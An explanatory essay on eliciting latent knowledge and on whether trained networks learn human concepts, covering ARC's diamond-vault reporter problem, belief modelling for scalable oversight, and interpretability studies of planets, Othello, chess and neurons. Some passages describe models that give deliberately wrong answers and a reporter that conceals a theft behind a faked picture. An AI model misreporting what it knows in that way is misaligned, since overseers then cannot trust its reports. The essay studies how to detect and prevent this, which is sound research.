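Suppose a machine describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, and someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. Christiano and colleagues think the machine should answer yes, because in the person's model, being the same chair explains why it looks the same. If somebody has swapped it for a lookalike, it looks the same because they chose a good match, and the claim that the chair has been standing there all along is plainly false. The reporter doesn't have to settle what "same" means, as long as it can tell these explanations apart.

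The approach even works, roughly, for a mistaken concept. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because a virus spread among them, the machine should answer that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner made them ill, it should answer no, even though the pattern is the same. A machine that looked only for the best match to the pattern, ignoring causes, would answer yes in both cases.

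Christiano and colleagues think such narrow answers may be enough for safety, because people who are safe and free to think can leave the harder questions to their future selves. They also argue that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. That seems too hasty, since the surgical patient cooled to 18 °C is a borderline case of being alive even when the operation is going as planned.

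### Where would the information about values come from?

The earlier doubt about whether familiar cases can settle unfamiliar ones comes from a response to ARC's report. The response argued that a solution would prove too much. Suppose a method learns from people's answers to a limited set of easy cases, never reports that the diamond is there when it isn't, and correctly reports that it is there in at least one case outside that set.

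The new case can then join the easy set, and the method can run again. As long as there is a predictor whose workings contain the information needed for each further case, the process can continue until it has answered every case correctly. Some cases will be so strange that people would have to extend their concepts to cover them. How they would do so depends on what they want the concepts for, but the original answers contained nothing about anyone's values.

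The argument's example is a dog. Moving or turning a dog does it no harm. But if surgeons could replace every molecule in its body with its mirror image, the dog would pass any ordinary examination and then starve, because its enzymes couldn't digest normal food. Nobody would mind the same change to a diamond, though quartz is a better comparison, because a diamond's crystal lattice is its own mirror image, while quartz has left-handed and right-handed forms that jewellers treat alike. To extend "healthy dog" and "quartz in the vault" correctly, a method has to treat this change as fatal to the dog but unimportant for the quartz.

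The authors admit they have no formal proof of impossibility. They also haven't shown that repeating the method would reach the goal. If each repetition moves a boundary half as far as the last, starting with 10 centimetres, the boundary will never move more than 20 centimetres in total.

Critics replied that the concept needn't have an answer for every case. The reporter could call strange cases ambiguous, and the AI could choose plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Another critic thought the argument assumes what it presents as mysterious. It starts with questions that have objective answers and ends with cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. If those cases were included from the beginning, there was never any reason to expect a method to handle them.

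The paper addresses the suggestion that a method could simply stop in time, replying that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value. Stopping at exactly the right place does require that knowledge, but stopping too early requires less. A reporter could flag both the dog and the quartz because each looks normal for a reason its owner has never heard of. The warning about the quartz would be unnecessary but do little harm. The reply is therefore an argument against a method that is both safe and useful everywhere. It doesn't rule out a reporter that detects a thief who hides the theft with a good picture, since that case is not ambiguous.

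### When a linear translation is enough

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask whether a machine could learn people's values even though people sometimes misjudge what they see. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because it appeared to be grasping it. A machine with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs could infer that they approved of grasping the ball rather than of placing the hand in front of it.

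In Lang and Forré's model, λ, ε and R each list one number for every feature a person cares about. λ lists how strongly each feature is really present, ε lists how strongly the person believes it is present, and R lists how much it is worth to them. The true value of what happened is λ·R, which is calculated by multiplying each number in λ by the feature's worth and adding up the results. The person's feedback is ε·R. If a safe diamond is worth 10, nothing else matters, and the diamond is stolen while the picture still looks perfect, then ε is 1 and λ is 0, so the feedback is 10 but the true value is 0.

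Nobody can write down λ and ε for a real person, so Lang and Forré replace them with a machine's own features, λ̂ for what happened and ε̂ for what the person would think happened. Their theorem concerns a linear ontology translation, a fixed table of numbers Ψ that turns the machine's features into the person's by multiplying and adding. If Ψλ̂ = λ and Ψε̂ = ε in every case, the machine's features can express any values that the person's can. The proof takes one line, where Ψᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged:

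λ̂·(ΨᵀR) = (Ψλ̂)·R = λ·R

The same holds for ε. Conversely, if the person's features could be worth any amount, the machine can express all the possibilities only if such a table exists.

The machine can look for weights on ε̂ that reproduce the feedback and then apply the same weights to λ̂, without anyone having to find the table. This gives the right values if the examples are varied enough. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, people rate computer code and never notice a security flaw. Their ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and the machine might learn to reward flaws. Adding one piece of code in which people do spot a flaw solves the problem, even if they still miss the flaw elsewhere.

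The result depends on the strong assumptions that a person's values are a weighted sum of features and that the translation is linear and exact. Christiano and colleagues' example of a translation rule, which checks whether variable 38 equals variable 187, isn't linear. If each variable is 0 or 1, the rule should give 1 for the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 for (0,1) and (1,0), so its outputs total 2 for the matching pairs and 0 for the others. But any linear rule gives equal totals for the two groups. A linear translation would work only if the machine already had a suitable extra feature, such as one for whether the variables match.

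Lang and Forré don't prove that real networks allow such a translation. They cite evidence that networks store many human concepts linearly, and assume that a very capable model would do so exactly.

They call the other requirement, finding ε̂, the most speculative part of the proposal. It needs a model that makes the same mistakes as the person in its internal features as well as in its answers. They suggest prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. In effect, they need a human simulator, which ARC was trying to avoid, to work out what people's feedback meant. The method fails if the simulator detects too much of what people missed. A model that detects the picture in front of the lens would link people's 10 points to a picture, and could learn that they value pictures.

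### What researchers have tried since

ARC ran a contest for solutions, and several groups have since run experiments on language models. Many of these experiments use "quirky" models, which researchers train to give wrong answers in particular circumstances. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts that Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared, and found that simple linear readouts of the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. *MechELK* (2026) describes a test of interpretability tools on three openly available models. The test materials include 1,200 factual questions for quirky models.

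Other researchers have tried to get the model to report on itself. Earlier projects trained a separate decoder to read the model's internal states, but *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with access to those states. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers train a model under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is. They hope that people using the model can then ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve.

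Experiments with quirky models test whether researchers can recover an answer that a model has but doesn't give. They don't test translation between ontologies, because the researchers know the right answers and the questions are already in human terms. The breaker's earlier objection applies to training under varied oversight. Training can only use evaluators that people can provide, so a model asked to answer for an ideal evaluator might answer as the best-informed person would. Such a model would report that the diamond is safe even if the thief had taken it using physics that nobody knows.

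## Human concepts inside trained neural networks

Quirky models already describe the world in human terms. It is less clear whether a network would learn human concepts by itself, and researchers' predictions differ widely.

Wentworth expects capable systems to converge on many of the concepts people use, because some summaries of the world are more useful than others to anyone trying to predict it. This expectation, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, goes further than the natural latent theorems, which don't establish that the world is full of such concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) restates it as the claim that networks represent things more and more alike as they grow, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

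Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to be alien. He wrote in 2022 that it would not build its thoughts from the concepts people use.

Others accept that today's networks are converging but attribute this to the data. People take photographs of things that interest them, at a human scale and with instruments designed around human theories. Satellite images and medical scans broaden the data, but people chose and measured those too. They also argue that data from more scales may never produce one unified picture, because singular limits separate the theories that describe those scales. This last argument seems weak, since light rays can be defined in terms of waves despite the singular limit between the two theories.

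Wentworth's view suggests that a network trained only on the echoes that bats hear would still form concepts like "tree" and "moth", though not "red", because echoes carry no information about colour. If shared data explains the convergence between human and network concepts, the network might group things quite differently, perhaps by how their surfaces reflect sound. On Yudkowsky's view, a network's power matters more than its data, so a sufficiently powerful one could form alien concepts even if it learned from our photographs.

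### Decoded, used and reliable

A claim that a network "has" a concept can mean several things. A concept is decodable if one can recover it from the network's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. The network uses the concept if changing those activations changes its output in the way one would expect from the concept. The concept is reliable if it stays correct in situations unlike the training data.

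Suppose a network sorts outdoor photographs into day and night. It probably computes something like brightness, and brighter scenes tend to be warmer, so a probe could decode the temperature fairly well. But the network doesn't need temperature to sort the photographs, and the probe would fail on a sunny ski slope, which is bright but cold.

Researchers can successfully decode a concept from a network by accident. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, and even methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish. One reason this happens with probes is that a probe with 768 weights can usually fit any labels on 700 examples, so researchers have to test it on new examples and compare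 the result with an untrained network.

### A network that predicts planets

Newton's gravitational force is a good test case because it is a human concept with an exact definition. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

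To find out whether the network had learned about forces, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, since a network that already worked with forces should need few examples. They then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law.

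Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received positions. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it had learned their layout only roughly, so it couldn't work out distances or calculate a force that depends on them.

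Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network would become robust to its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it received, and used linear probes to look for two sets of concepts.

| Past positions available | R² for Newton's force | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
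| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees only two positions has little choice. If r₀ and r₁ are the previous and current positions and Δt is a short time step, then

next position ≈ 2·r₁ − r₀ + a·Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, so the network has to work out a. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continue the curve. The ellipse network also predicted better, because noise in any one position affected it less.

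This result is some evidence against the idea that better prediction will lead every system to the same concepts. Anyone could still calculate the force from the ellipse network's inputs, because in these simulations it depends only on the planet's position. But someone searching the network for a number that represents the force would find only a rough match.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would make better predictions in unfamiliar situations. If a comet hit a planet and changed its speed, the network with two positions should predict correctly again within a couple of steps, while the ellipse network would keep using points from the old orbit for a hundred. Neither would predict correctly if the sun lost half its mass, because every sun in the training data had the same mass, so even the network that represents Newton's force almost perfectly has learned it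 only for that mass.

Large language models can state Newton's law, but their training data includes textbooks that explain it, so they are poor evidence about what a network would discover by itself.

### The corridor again

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on walks along a line of up to five places, much like de Blanc's corridor. Each walk was a list of steps and pauses, and the networks learned to predict the next item. With five places, their top prediction was always a legal move, so they must have kept track of where each walk was on the line.

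The researchers then gave each place a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled walks. A network that relies on a representation of places should give the same label to any two walks that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 on this and 0.68 on telling different places apart. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92.

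When the networks made mistakes, they tended to confuse places that allow the same next moves, as the three middle places of this corridor all do. De Blanc's agent couldn't tell its middle places apart by sight either. A goal such as "stand in the third place" would therefore depend on a distinction that the network made internally but often didn't apply to a new task.

The board game Othello gave similar results. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on Othello games and then taught it to output the position of every disc. The network often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right.

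Researchers have decoded the Othello board from networks trained to predict moves. How well this works depends on whether each disc is labeled by color or by whether it belongs to the player about to move. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the board inside a network, and its moves changed to fit the edited board, so the network was using the board to predict moves. But when Vafa and colleagues set new tasks about the board, a transformer trained on 20 million games did no better than one that started from scratch. Both scored about 0.7 for treating identical boards alike, and the one trained on games was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

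### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, comes closer to a test on other data because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues decoded many human chess concepts from it, such as the balance of material between the players. This result favors Wentworth's expectation over the explanation from shared data, although people invented the rules of chess.

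Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented a concept as a list of weights v on the numbers z inside the network. They took cases where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another and searched for weights that satisfied

v·z(better line) ≥ v·z(worse line)

They kept only concepts that seemed new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four improved. (The final version appeared as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).)

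Four players are too few to measure the effect well, and practice may account for some of it. Still, the experiment suggests that the best human players can learn a concept that is new to them. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are both new to them and learnable, because the researchers had already discarded those that the other network couldn't learn.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report results closer to what Yudkowsky expects. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. They describe the network as drifting towards alien representations.

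A less dramatic explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and the network may no longer need information about "control of the centre" once it has used it to evaluate a position. The concept might also survive in a form that the researchers' methods miss. The result of their reliability test is harder to explain away. They used 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings don't help, and recognition of the concepts fell by 10 to 20 per cent.

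### Do networks agree about what is alike?

Most research on convergence compares networks without naming any concepts. Researchers show two networks the same items, such as pictures and their captions, and measure how similarly the networks arrange them. Gröger and colleagues found that widely used measures give big networks a higher score even if the networks have nothing in common.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate for one popular measure, centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose each of two networks represents an item by d numbers, all completely random, and we compare n items. The expected score is about d/(n + d) instead of 0. For 1,000 items:

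| Numbers per item | Score for two unrelated networks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 |

Deeper networks get another advantage because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers means more pairs to compare, which raises the best score that would arise by chance.

The remedy is to shuffle the items, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and measure the score the networks get by chance. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, the convergence that earlier researchers had reported in the overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. If we list the ten pictures closest to a given picture in one network, and the ten captions closest to its caption in another, the lists overlap more than chance predicts (about 1 per cent for 1,000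 items), and the overlap is greater for bigger networks. The distances between neighbours did not match in the same way.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison varied two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items were neighbours, while the global ones also depended on numerical distances or similarities. They devised a global measure that does not compare distances. It links all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models share. Agreement on these links also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

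Some of that flattening occurs because the requirement was so strict. At the middle setting, a shared link counts for e^(−100·|ln ratio|), where the ratio compares its lengths in the two models. A link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. Two models' distances could therefore become much more alike while their score stayed close to zero.

These results support a moderate form of the convergence hypothesis, but shared data could also explain them, because the models learned from pictures, videos and text that people produced. Two networks could also agree about neighbours but disagree about the cases that matter most for goals. For example, both might represent a chimpanzee as more like a human than like any other animal, but only one might classify it as a person.

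Vision networks may not group objects the way people do, even when they learn from photographs taken by people. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test in which people and vision networks pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. Most of the networks picked the cat, because they relied more on features such as background colour and texture.

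Their team at Google DeepMind corrected this in stages. They had millions of human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, and a large network trained on so few would soon overfit and lose other skills. So they left a powerful network unchanged and trained a small linear layer on top of it to imitate the human choices. They then used this combined model to generate millions of judgements about a million other pictures, and retrained further networks on those. The retrained networks agreed with people much more often, and were better at learning a new category from a single picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

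The small linear layer could only reweight and recombine what the original network had already computed, so much of what the layer needed to imitate human judgements was decodable from that network, although the network's own comparisons weren't organised that way. The improvement on other tasks suggests that human groupings are useful and not just familiar. But people also chose the categories in those tasks, so a network that groups things as we do would have an advantage.

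### Reading single neurons

A neuron in a network computes one number from many inputs. Researchers had long thought that most neurons were hopeless to interpret. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

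In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts have mostly been misread. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures come from a neuron extending its original job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

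Reactions to the essay varied. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

A neuron that people can understand may not match a human concept. *MIT Technology Review* reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The shape is a clear concept, but someone who wanted a machine to look after cats couldn't use it because it doesn't distinguish cats from cars.

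In research for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron makes the same contribution for two unrelated inputs. It makes the model more likely to output the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

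The evidence goes beyond decoding, because the researchers also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. However, neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the best single neuron for a concept may be only an approximation to it.

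The number of neurons is a practical obstacle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (roughly a word). At one description a second, reading about the neurons for a single token would take more than three days.

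The descriptions also have errors. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were 95 per cent accurate when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. If the error rate is 5 per cent for both firing and non-firing passages, and a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, then only about one in fifty of the passages predicted to make it fire would do so.

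testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers wanted to interpret networks partly to anticipate what they would do in unexpected situations. There is some encouraging evidence on this. From the descriptions alone, the model working for Tigges and colleagues could write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

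Anyone planning to use a neuron as a machine's goal would also need to search for the inputs that make it fire most and check whether the neuron's description still fits them. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of search on the outputs of image networks. They found pictures that looked like television static, which the networks classified as robins and cheetahs with more than 99 per cent confidence. Newer networks may do better, but neuron descriptions that are accurate on ordinary text are not enough to show that.
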